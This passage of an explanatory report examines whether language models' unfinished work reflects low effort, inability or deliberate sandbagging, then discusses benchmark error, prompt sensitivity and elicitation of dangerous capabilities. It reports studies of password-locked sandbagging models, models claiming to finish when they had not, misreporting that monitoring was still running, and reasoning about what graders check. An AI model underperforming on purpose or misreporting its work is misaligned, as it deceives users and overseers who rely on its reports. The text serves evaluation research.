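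|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo's code edits | Edit format | Model, tasks | Correctness rose sharply and placeholders fell | Older GPT-4 gained as much; later models varied | Low effort in some failures, badly applied edits in more |
| May or December | Month in the prompt | Model, one request | Length, slightly | One failed attempt; one claimed success without figures | None of the three; sensitivity to wording would be enough |
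| Nine dates, six models | Date in the prompt | Everything else | Correctness of single answers, with smaller changes in scores | Reruns with the same date were identical | Sensitivity to wording |
| Promised tips | A sentence about payment | Model, request | Length, possibly | Larger tests found no reliable gain in accuracy | None of the three |
| Emotional appeals | An added sentence | Model, questions | Correctness, mostly with weak prompts | No significant gain in 2024 | None of the three |
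| o3-mini's 8,192-word texts | Exact target became a minimum | Model, tasks, number of words | Length, greatly | The change barely affected GPT-4o | Low effort |
| GPT-4o's 1,000-word essay | Call for detail, temperature | Model, topic | Length tripled | A larger test found nearly full-length replies without the call | Low effort in one essay |
| Tower of Hanoi, 8 to 10 disks | Fewer moves per reply | Puzzle | Little; wrong moves continued | Two later studies agreed that length limits were not the main obstacle | Inability to carry out a long procedure reliably |
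| Claude Code's default | Effort setting | Model weights | Quality, slightly | Anthropic's tests and user complaints agreed | Low effort caused by a setting |
| Claude Code's word limits | A line in the system prompt | Model weights | One evaluation score, slightly | Two models showed the same drop | Low effort caused by an instruction |
| Questions with a warning about high scores | Stated consequences | Questions | Correctness fell | An earlier mathematics study found a similar effect | Deliberate underperformance |

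The o3-mini case is the clearest example of low effort. The evidence for inability in the Tower of Hanoi is weaker, since a model might still solve the puzzle under other conditions.

### The case for calling low effort non-strategic

Low effort is "non-strategic" if the omissions serve no aim of the model's. Placeholders are some evidence of this, because they mark exactly where work is missing, and a model hiding an ability would do better to leave no such mark. The edit format and the default effort setting also affected the quality of the work, although neither changes the consequences of a good result.

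Promised rewards change the consequences, but they did not reliably raise accuracy. This is only modest evidence, because money may not motivate a model that has other aims. Zhou and Ackerman's writing competition is a better test, since even outcomes the models had ranked highly did not improve their entries. But a model might still hold back for a reason that neither experiment included, such as avoiding new restrictions.

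Low effort is not always obvious, either. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* describes models that stop early and claim to have finished, mostly on larger or more difficult tasks. This account is based on the writer's own experience and gives no rate.

For its May 2026 report on the safety of Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic gave models records of programming sessions with hidden problems, such as failed tests or missing features, and asked them to summarise the work. Claude Mythos Preview failed to mention important problems 27.6 percent of the time, compared with 3.7 percent for Opus 4.8. The models had not done the recorded work themselves, so the test measures honest reporting, not how often they leave work unfinished.

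In another of Anthropic's tests, models analysed data with a few faulty measurements. In the most common failure, the model noticed that the code handled these measurements badly but reported the resulting numbers anyway. Anthropic argues that many failures that once reflected a lack of ability are now better seen as alignment failures, in which a model does not do what its developer and users want. Such failures aren't necessarily deliberate underperformance. Anthropic suggests that the model may be too focused on the immediate task, or that adjusting to the new information would be inconvenient.

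### Work that nobody checks

A model that put the appearance of success ahead of actual success would try to score well and save effort only where it expected no check. This would also be strategic, but it does not fit the usual definition of sandbagging. Early in its training, Opus 4.8 sometimes reasoned about what a grader would check, even though nobody had told it that it was being graded. Anthropic took this as a sign that the model had this tendency at that stage, but saw no clear examples in the final model.

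*The More Honest AI Gets, the More Hidden Its Laziness* (2026), a commentary on Anthropic's report, argues that training on measurable results encourages models to leave work unfinished when nobody is checking. Its evidence comes from long working sessions, where tasks are both harder and less closely checked, so it can't show whether the model did so for that reason. A better test would use the same long task every time and vary which parts the model expects someone to check.

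### Why a hidden motive remains possible

A model could underperform on purpose by making ordinary-looking mistakes, so its behaviour alone can't rule out a hidden motive. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) tested how well investigators can detect such a model. One team prepared five models and trained two of them to do worse on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password. The password didn't help answer the questions, so higher scores with it proved that the models already had the ability.

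A second team had 160 hours to find the two underperforming models among the five by reading their replies, changing prompts and examining their internal activity. It classified one model correctly, missing one that underperformed and wrongly flagging all three normal ones. It then got 80 more hours and permission to train the models, and classified two correctly. Training on a single correct demonstration restored the hidden abilities, but it sometimes improved the normal models too, so improvement was not a reliable sign of underperformance.

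The experiment involved one team of investigators and only a few models, and the models that underperformed had been trained directly to do so. A model that planned its failures in written reasoning might be easier to catch.

Searches of real test records have found little sign of deliberate underperformance, or sandbagging. Anthropic had Claude Mythos Preview grade 780 transcripts from Opus 4.8's dangerous-capability tests. Researchers read the five it had scored as suspicious and found no clear sandbagging. In a later report covering Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic said its monitoring had found no instances of it. These results make frequent, obvious sandbagging unlikely, but Taylor and colleagues' experiment shows that transcripts can fail to reveal it.

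A visible placeholder should make deliberate underperformance less likely, though it can't rule it out. Suppose that 1 percent of unfinished programs were left that way deliberately, and that placeholders appear in 10 percent of those but in 80 percent of the rest. Out of 10,000 unfinished programs, 7,930 would have placeholders, and about 0.1 percent of these (10) would be deliberate cases. Of the 2,070 without placeholders, about 4 percent (90) would be deliberate. These figures are invented, but they illustrate why an unmarked omission deserves more suspicion than a placeholder.

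### The company's motive and the model's

Many users suspected a wish to save computation, but that would be the company's motive, and the model would not need to share it. When Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default setting, the model did less because it received a different setting. Nobody has shown that OpenAI shortened ChatGPT's replies to save money, but if it did, the model would not have needed a preference about costs.

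If low effort results from a company's decision, the output should change on a particular date and only in products where the company made the change, as happened with Claude Code's default. A motive in the model should instead make the output vary with the consequences described in the prompt, whichever product the user has. Training can make the two harder to distinguish. If a company rewarded short replies to cut costs, the model would tend to be brief in every product without having learned the company's goal of saving money.

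### Possible causes of low effort

Of the possible causes of low effort, instructions and settings that call for less work have the best experimental support. The evidence includes the effects of word limits in Claude Code's system prompt and of added sentences about hurry and futility. But these results explain GPT-4 Turbo's placeholders only if OpenAI added a similar instruction.

Models could learn low effort by imitating the example replies that developers use in training or the much larger body of text from the web. In experiments on example replies, Bai and colleagues changed a model's longest output by changing the longest example, and Kane and colleagues trained a model to abandon lists by giving it examples of unfinished ones. A matching model trained only on complete lists was meant to finish them every time. These experiments show that example replies can produce the behaviour,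 but they don't establish that this happened in GPT-4 Turbo or any other ordinary chat model.

The evidence about web text is less direct. GPT-4 Turbo used fewer placeholders when it wrote diffs, which fits the idea that it was imitating web text, since diffs are usually meant for software to process. But the difference was only eight tasks. A developer could test the idea by training two copies of a model, one of them without abbreviated code in its training text, and counting the placeholders each produces. OpenAI has published no such comparison for GPT-4 Turbo.

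Training that rewards brevity would more naturally explain why GPT-4 Turbo also truncated tables and lists. Ma and Liu suspect such training, but they also cite research in which rating systems gave higher scores to long, detailed answers. Developers may have responded by penalising length too heavily, which would make models too brief. Since training could push length in either direction, measuring the effect would require training the same model with and without a reward for brevity.

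### Asking a model why it stopped

A user with an unfinished list might ask the model why it stopped. Kane and colleagues tried this with the model they had trained to abandon lists and with the matching model trained to finish them. One question was "Why do you sometimes stop partway through a list of items?" The researchers also supplied the start of the answer, "Honestly, the real reason I truncate multi-item tasks is", for the model to continue.

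Kane and colleagues used five such questions and five openings written as a third party's description of the model, such as a bug report. They collected 100 replies to each from both models. Another language model checked whether each reply admitted the behaviour, described it clearly or gave a plausible cause. The two models' replies did so at indistinguishable rates.

These answers are not evidence that a model abandons lists, let alone of why, because the openings already stated that it did, and a language model can write a reasonable continuation whether or not that is true. A neutral question without a supplied opening might get more accurate answers, but the study did not test whether models explain themselves correctly when asked that way.

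Explanations models give without such prompting can be wrong too. o3-mini replied to Zhang and colleagues that it could not write 8,192 words, but its replies to the "at least" wording showed that this statement was a poor guide to its ability.

A model that states a plan to do badly does not always carry it out. *In-Context Environments Induce Evaluation-Awareness in Language Models* (2026) examined models' written reasoning under prompts designed to encourage underperformance. On the MMLU questions that GPT-4o mini had answered correctly under ordinary conditions, it showed an intention to underperform but still gave the correct answer 78 percent of the time. Someone who read only the reasoning would have greatly overestimated how often the model underperformed.

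An admission is more useful when a tester can check it. *The More Honest AI Gets* reproduces a case in which Opus 4.8 repeatedly reported that it was monitoring automated software tests. When the user asked directly, it said the monitoring had stopped several turns earlier. A tester could use a log to confirm when the monitoring stopped, but not to find out why the model had kept reporting that it was running.

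As an alternative to questioning a model, Kane and colleagues propose fine-tuning it on openly lazy replies while updating only a small, random share of its weights. A model that already has the habit should learn to show it more readily. The method distinguished the list-abandoning model from its matching partner, most clearly when the researchers updated 10 to 50 percent of the weights. When they compared five models with different hidden habits and updated only 5 percent, all five learned the lazy behaviour poorly, including the one that already had it. A positive result would also not show whether the habit came from imitation, a reward for brevity or something else.

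## What one benchmark run can show

Many published benchmark scores come from a single run, with no further tests to separate low effort from inability. To see what such a score can show, let p_i(c) be the probability that a model solves question i under conditions c. On a benchmark with n questions, the model's average chance of success under those conditions is

A(c) = [p_1(c) + p_2(c) + … + p_n(c)] / n

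The score from one run is an estimate of A(c). Capability is the highest A(c) that any fair conditions would produce.

Suppose a benchmark has three programming tasks, one of them the bank-statement program. Given a plain request, the model completes them with probabilities of 0.9, 0.3 and 0.3, so A(c) is 0.5. When the prompt asks for every function in full, the probabilities are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, and A(c) is 0.8. A tester who repeated the plain request a thousand times would get very close to 0.5 but would not learn that the model scores 0.8 with the other prompt.

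### Questions, chance and conditions

A score can differ from capability for three reasons. The benchmark may contain unusually easy or hard questions, the model may have been lucky or unlucky on this run, and the tester may have chosen conditions that don't bring out the model's best work.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives formulas for the errors due to the choice of questions and to chance. He treats the questions as a random sample from a much larger set of similar ones. If a model gets a share s of n questions right, the standard error of its score is √(s(1 − s)/n). For a model that gets 70 percent of 96 questions right, the standard error is 4.7 points, so the 95 percent interval runs from about 61 to 79 percent.

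The squared standard error over n questions is (V_q + V_r)/n. V_q measures how much the model's chance of success differs between questions, and V_r measures how much its marks on the same question vary between runs. Answering each question K times and averaging the marks divides V_r by K but leaves V_q unchanged.

In one of Miller's examples, the chance of success ranges evenly from 0 to 1 across the questions, which makes V_q 1/12 and V_r 1/6. The table below applies these values to 96 questions. It also assumes that A(c) has a standard deviation of 2 points across reasonable wordings of the prompt. All figures are in percentage points:

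| Runs | Error from chance | Error from questions | Error from conditions | Combined error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.2 | 2.9 | 2.0 | 5.5 |
| 4 | 2.1 | 2.9 | 2.0 | 4.1 |
| 100 | 0.4 | 2.9 | 2.0 | 3.6 |

Repeating the run reduces only the error from chance. Four runs cut the combined error by a quarter, and the next 96 runs remove little more.

Miller advises against setting the temperature to zero to eliminate chance. On a true-or-false question, a model with a 60 percent chance of success would then always succeed, and one with a 40 percent chance would always fail. In his example, this raises V_q from 1/12 to 1/4. The standard error of a single run stays the same, but repeating the run no longer reduces it.

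The error from the choice of questions matters only when generalising beyond them. NIST's *New Report*, which summarises a statistical guide from February 2026, distinguishes benchmark accuracy (performance on the exact questions in the benchmark) from generalized accuracy (performance on all similar questions). Two models can differ reliably in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

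Many published error bars cover only part of the uncertainty. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) found several benchmarks whose intervals reflect only reruns of the same questions, and advises treating them as lower bounds on the uncertainty. OpenAI computes its intervals by resampling a model's attempts at the same problems, and acknowledges that they can be too narrow as a result.

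### Six flips in 96 questions

Changing the test conditions can alter many answers without changing the score much. In Zahran and colleagues' date experiment, a different date flipped a median of 6.6 percent of answers, or about six in 96. Suppose each flip is equally likely to go from right to wrong or from wrong to right. Six flips then cancel out 31 percent of the time and all go the same way once in 32 cases. The average change in either direction is 1.9 questions, or 2.0 points, close to the observed median of 2.3 points.

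Omitted code differs from random flips because a missing function can make a correct program fail but hardly ever makes a wrong one pass. If low effort makes six correct answers fail on a 96-question benchmark, the score falls by 6.3 points. The difference between random flips and one-sided losses grows with the size of the benchmark. On 960 questions with the same flip rate, about 63 answers would change. Random flips would move the score by about 0.7 points on average, while one-sided losses would lower it by 6.6 points.

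Adding questions therefore reduces the error from random flips but not a loss that affects the whole benchmark. In Messing's MMLU example, four wordings of the prompt produced scores between 83.9 and 85.3 percent, and wording accounted for only 2.7 percent of the total error variance. A fifth wording left out the instruction to answer with a letter, and many replies broke off early. Marking those replies as wrong would have raised wording's share to 70 percent, but Messing excluded the fifth wording because it changed the required answer format. A tester who had used only that wording would have seen a low score and might have blamed the model.

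### One hundred answers to each question

Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025), in *Prompting Science Report 1*, measured how much answers vary between runs. They asked GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini each of the 198 GPQA Diamond questions 100 times with each of four prompts. The first was the benchmark's usual prompt, which specifies an answer format. The second left out the format, the third opened with a polite request, and the fourth opened with an order.

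The researchers then counted how many questions each model passed under three standards. With the usual prompt, GPT-4o passed about 30 percent of the questions if it had to be right all 100 times, 36 percent if it had to be right at least 90 times, and 47 percent if it had to be right at least 51 times. All three figures come from the same set of answers, so the choice of standard alone changed the result by about 17 percentage points.

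The strictest standard suits someone who can't tolerate errors, and the most lenient suits someone who asks several times and takes the majority answer. One success may be enough to support a claim about capability, but not on multiple-choice questions. With four options and 100 attempts, a blind guesser would get practically every question right at least once.

Meincke and colleagues also compared these results with the 25 percent expected from guessing, and found that GPT-4o did not do significantly better than that under the strictest standard. The comparison is fair only if the guesser picks an answer once and repeats it 100 times. Someone who guessed at random each time would almost never pass a question, even under the 51-out-of-100 standard.

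The effect of the prompt also depended on the standard for a correct result. Leaving out the instruction on answer format lowered GPT-4o's score by 8.6 points when the model had to answer a question correctly every time, but by a statistically insignificant 1.5 points when it only had to be right in a majority of attempts. The instruction apparently made the model more consistent but did little to change which answer it usually gave.

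The polite request and the order gave GPT-4o similar overall results, but on individual questions it scored up to 61 points higher or 63 points lower with the polite request. The test used 100 independent answers per question, compared with 25 in the same group's later study of tips and threats. With 100 answers, chance would rarely produce a gap above 25 points on any of the 198 questions. The largest differences are therefore probably real, but they don't provide a rule for choosing a prompt.

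### How far wording moves a score

Researchers disagree about how much prompts affect benchmark results. In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) added typos, extra spaces, irrelevant text and paraphrases to questions from eight benchmarks. These changes accounted for up to half of the variance in whether a model's answers were correct. A single type of change altered the ranking of models in 63 percent of cases.

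The study's average losses on multiple-choice questions were smaller, at 2.6 points for Claude Opus 4.5 and 5.1 for GPT-5. Even these figures are high, because the researchers used the most harmful change in each category. They ran each version only once, so some of the variance they attribute to wording may be due to chance.

*Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang and colleagues, 2025) argues that much of models' apparent sensitivity to the prompt comes from rigid scoring. The study tested seven models on six benchmarks with 12 prompt templates. The accuracy of Google's Gemma 2 on science questions had a standard deviation of 28 points across the templates when scored with a common method that compares the probabilities of the answer options. The standard deviation fell to half a point when another language model judged whether each written answer was correct.

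Even with better marking, a question's mark can change from one template to another. In a check by human markers, only 73 percent of questions got the same mark under all 12 templates, and on GPQA only 52 percent did. The averages were steady partly because changes to individual answers cancelled out.

Even modest variation in scores can produce a wide gap between the best and worst. *Dating the Model* (Sanz-Guerrero, Bui and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models under every date in 2024. The gap between a model's best and worst dates averaged 2.5 points on multiple-choice questions and 7.75 on GSM8K. These gaps compare the extremes of a whole year. If the daily scores follow a bell curve, two random dates would typically differ by only about half a point on multiple-choice questions and 1.5 points on GSM8K. No date was consistently better across models or benchmarks.

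These benchmarks mostly measure correctness, and the amount a model writes may vary differently. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) found that prompts explained 36 percent of the variance in the originality of creative work but only 4 percent of the variance in how many ideas a reply contained. Differences between replies by the same model to the same prompt accounted for 34 percent of the variance in the number of ideas. One short list is therefore poor evidence that a model usually stops early.

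### High scores and low scores

A high score is better evidence of ability than a low score is of inability. Capability is the highest A(c), so a run under any fair conditions can overestimate it only through luck with the questions or answers. If a model scores 70 percent on 96 questions, we can be 95 percent confident that it can achieve at least 62 percent on similar ones. The run sets no upper limit, because the model might score higher under conditions the tester didn't try.

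A high score can overstate what a model can do. The model may have seen the answers in training, which is why the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science suggests keeping questions or answers private. Guessing can produce a respectable score on a yes-or-no test, although luck would not produce 70 percent on 96 four-option questions. The score may also be the best of many attempts.

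A low score is evidence of inability only to the extent that the tester has tried to raise the score. The same GPT-4 Turbo model scored 20 percent with one of Aider's edit formats and 61 percent with the other, which shows how misleading it can be to test under a single set of conditions. *The Elicitation Game* reports that researchers have drawn out previously hidden capabilities from models, sometimes long after release.

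### Choosing the best prompt

Trying many prompts makes a low score more informative, but it can also inflate a high score, because the best of many results is partly luck. *On the Stability of Prompt Ranking in Large Language Model Evaluation* (Du, Liang and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 prompts on three small models, using five random samples of questions from each of two benchmarks. Even with 200 questions per sample, no prompt came first in more than three of the five samples. For Mistral's model on MMLU, a different prompt came first in each sample.

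The researchers found that clearly bad prompts were easy to identify and that the ranking changed mostly among prompts with similar average scores. A tester can therefore discard the worst prompts after a fairly small trial, but still needs to test the top-scoring prompt on new questions. That prompt's score on the new questions is only a lower bound on capability, since a better prompt may exist.

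Developers can benefit from the same kind of luck by testing several models and publishing only the best result. Messing cites the 27 private versions of Meta's Llama 4 tested on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two replies. He estimates that, among 27 equally good models with the typical number of votes at launch, luck alone would raise the top model's score by 10 points on the Arena's rating scale. With a single AI judge and a single judging prompt instead of human voters, the gain would be 41 points, enough to win about 56 percent of matches against an equal opponent. More matches reduce the luck in the human votes but not the quirks of a single judge.

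### When one run is enough

A single run with one prompt is often adequate for a rough ranking, but it may put similar models in the wrong order. Hua and colleagues tested seven models with 12 prompt templates. The models' rankings under these templates had an average correlation of 0.95 on the science questions and 0.90 on GPQA, where 1 means an identical order. Among the four small open models, however, the correlation on GPQA was only 0.50.

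Comparing two models question by question is more precise than comparing their total scores, because hard questions tend to be hard for both. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, illustrates this with HumanEval, which has 164 programming tasks. If two models each solve about half the tasks, their total scores must differ by about 11 percentage points for the difference to be statistically significant. Comparing them by question reduces this threshold to about 8 points, and also averaging over many runs reduces it to between 2 and 4.

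Many gaps between models on leaderboards are smaller than their uncertainty. Messing re-examined the ranking of 17 models on Terminal-Bench 2.0, which tests models on computer tasks. The published intervals separated four of the 16 pairs of neighbouring models. Once he included variation between the programs that give the models their tools and instructions, the intervals separated none.

The expected success rate in everyday use is the average of A(c) over the conditions users create, weighted by how common each condition is. If 80 percent of users send the plain request from the three-program example and 20 percent ask for every function in full, the expected success rate is 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.8, or 56 percent. The model's capability of 80 percent would be a poor forecast for these users.

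Such a test should include typos if real users make them. Romanou and colleagues tested word-level changes such as typos and altered spacing, and the most harmful of these lowered accuracy on multiple-choice questions by 6.5 points for Claude Opus 4.5 and 9.3 points for GPT-5. A test with clean wording would overestimate how well these models do for people who type carelessly.

### Ruling out a dangerous ability

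To rule out a dangerous ability, a tester has to search for the best conditions instead of sampling ordinary ones. Even a score of zero leaves some doubt. If a model fails all 96 tasks in a run, its average chance of success under those conditions is probably below 3 percent. But an attacker can try repeatedly. At 3 percent per attempt, an attacker who made 100 independent attempts would succeed at least once about 95 percent of the time. The attacker may also find better conditions than the tester did.

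The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI addresses elicitation. The code is a voluntary way for developers to meet the requirements of the EU's AI Act. The European Commission could begin enforcing those requirements on 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The code's safety chapter covers only models that pose systemic risks.

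According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), the code requires these developers to use at least state-of-the-art elicitation methods, minimise both under-elicitation and deception by the model, and match both the resources of likely attackers and the model's expected use. Suggested measures include more computing time per answer, better prompts, tools and fine-tuning.

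The *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) allows less advanced methods if they can conclusively rule out a systemic risk. This exception makes sense for a model whose limits are obvious from its size or training. A low score on a simple test should not be enough to rule out a risk, because the model might have done better with stronger elicitation.

*A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, calls for testing the upper limit of what models can do, including with carefully written prompts and external tools. METR, an American tester, has a similar aim but also includes gains from fine-tuning. It would not count a placeholder as evidence that a model lacks an ability.

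The International Network asks testers to record each change they make during elicitation, the reason for it, and its effect on the results. Outsiders can use this record to judge how hard the testers tried to raise the score and whether their last few attempts were still raising it.

Testers can check their elicitation methods on models whose abilities they already know. *The Elicitation Game* does this with models that show a capability only when given a password, like those in Taylor and colleagues' experiment. If a method can't bring out an ability that the password reveals, its failure on an ordinary model is weak evidence that the model lacks the ability. Success would give some reason to trust the method, but an ability hidden by a password may be easier to recover than one that a model has only partly learned.

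### Scores and effort settings

Reasoning effort is one of the conditions in A(c), and studies published in 2026 used very different levels. Romanou and colleagues ran GPT-5 with minimal thinking and describe its results as a lower bound. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues turned reasoning off for GPT-5.1. Belotti and colleagues, in their study of payment, chose high effort wherever it was available. Differences between the models' scores across these studies would therefore partly reflect the settings.

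Naming the model without its effort setting is especially risky when the default changes, as it did between Claude Opus 5 and Opus 5.5. A test of both at their defaults would not separate the difference between the models from the difference between their effort levels.

In their safety reports, developers vary the amount of computation in other ways. The Future of Life Institute's survey of eight developers mentions flexible token limits in tests of hacking ability, and results based on five attempts in tests concerning chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Both methods can bring a result closer to a model's capability, but that result isn't comparable with one from a single attempt under a tight limit.

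Messing treats a change of reasoning mode as a separate experimental factor, not as another prompt wording. The simplest way to do this is to publish a score for each effort level, with the average number of tokens used. If the score is flat from medium to maximum effort, more reasoning of the same kind probably won't help. If it is still rising at the highest level, the model's capability may be greater than any of the published scores. Every level should have a token limit high enough for the model to finish, because otherwise longer reasoning could lower the score by leaving no room for the answer.

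### Capabilities and motives

When a model succeeds, its ability is easier to verify than its motive, because a tester can check whether a program works but has to infer a motive. A model can't solve a hard new problem by pretending to be able to, so a tester who has ruled out leaked answers and luck doesn't need to know its motive.

A failure is harder to interpret. Suppose that a model makes a full attempt at a task with probability e, and that a full attempt succeeds with probability a. If anything less than a full attempt always fails, the model succeeds with probability a × e. An able model that makes a full attempt half the time (a = 0.9, e = 0.5) scores 45 percent on average, and so does a less able model that always makes one (a = 0.45, e = 1). Anyone who reads 45 percent as the limit of a model's ability is assuming that e is 1.

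The International Network separates tests of capability from tests of propensity, which measure how likely a model is to behave in a certain way. The distinction helps in planning tests, but a claim that a model cannot do something depends on both. The EU code's requirement to minimise deception during testing reflects the same problem.

A tester doesn't always need to know why a model made little effort. Better prompts, higher effort settings and fine-tuning may raise the score whether the model was holding back deliberately or just stopping early. If several teams use different methods and none can raise the score, inability becomes the more likely explanation for the low score. That conclusion is weaker for a model that might resist all of those methods.
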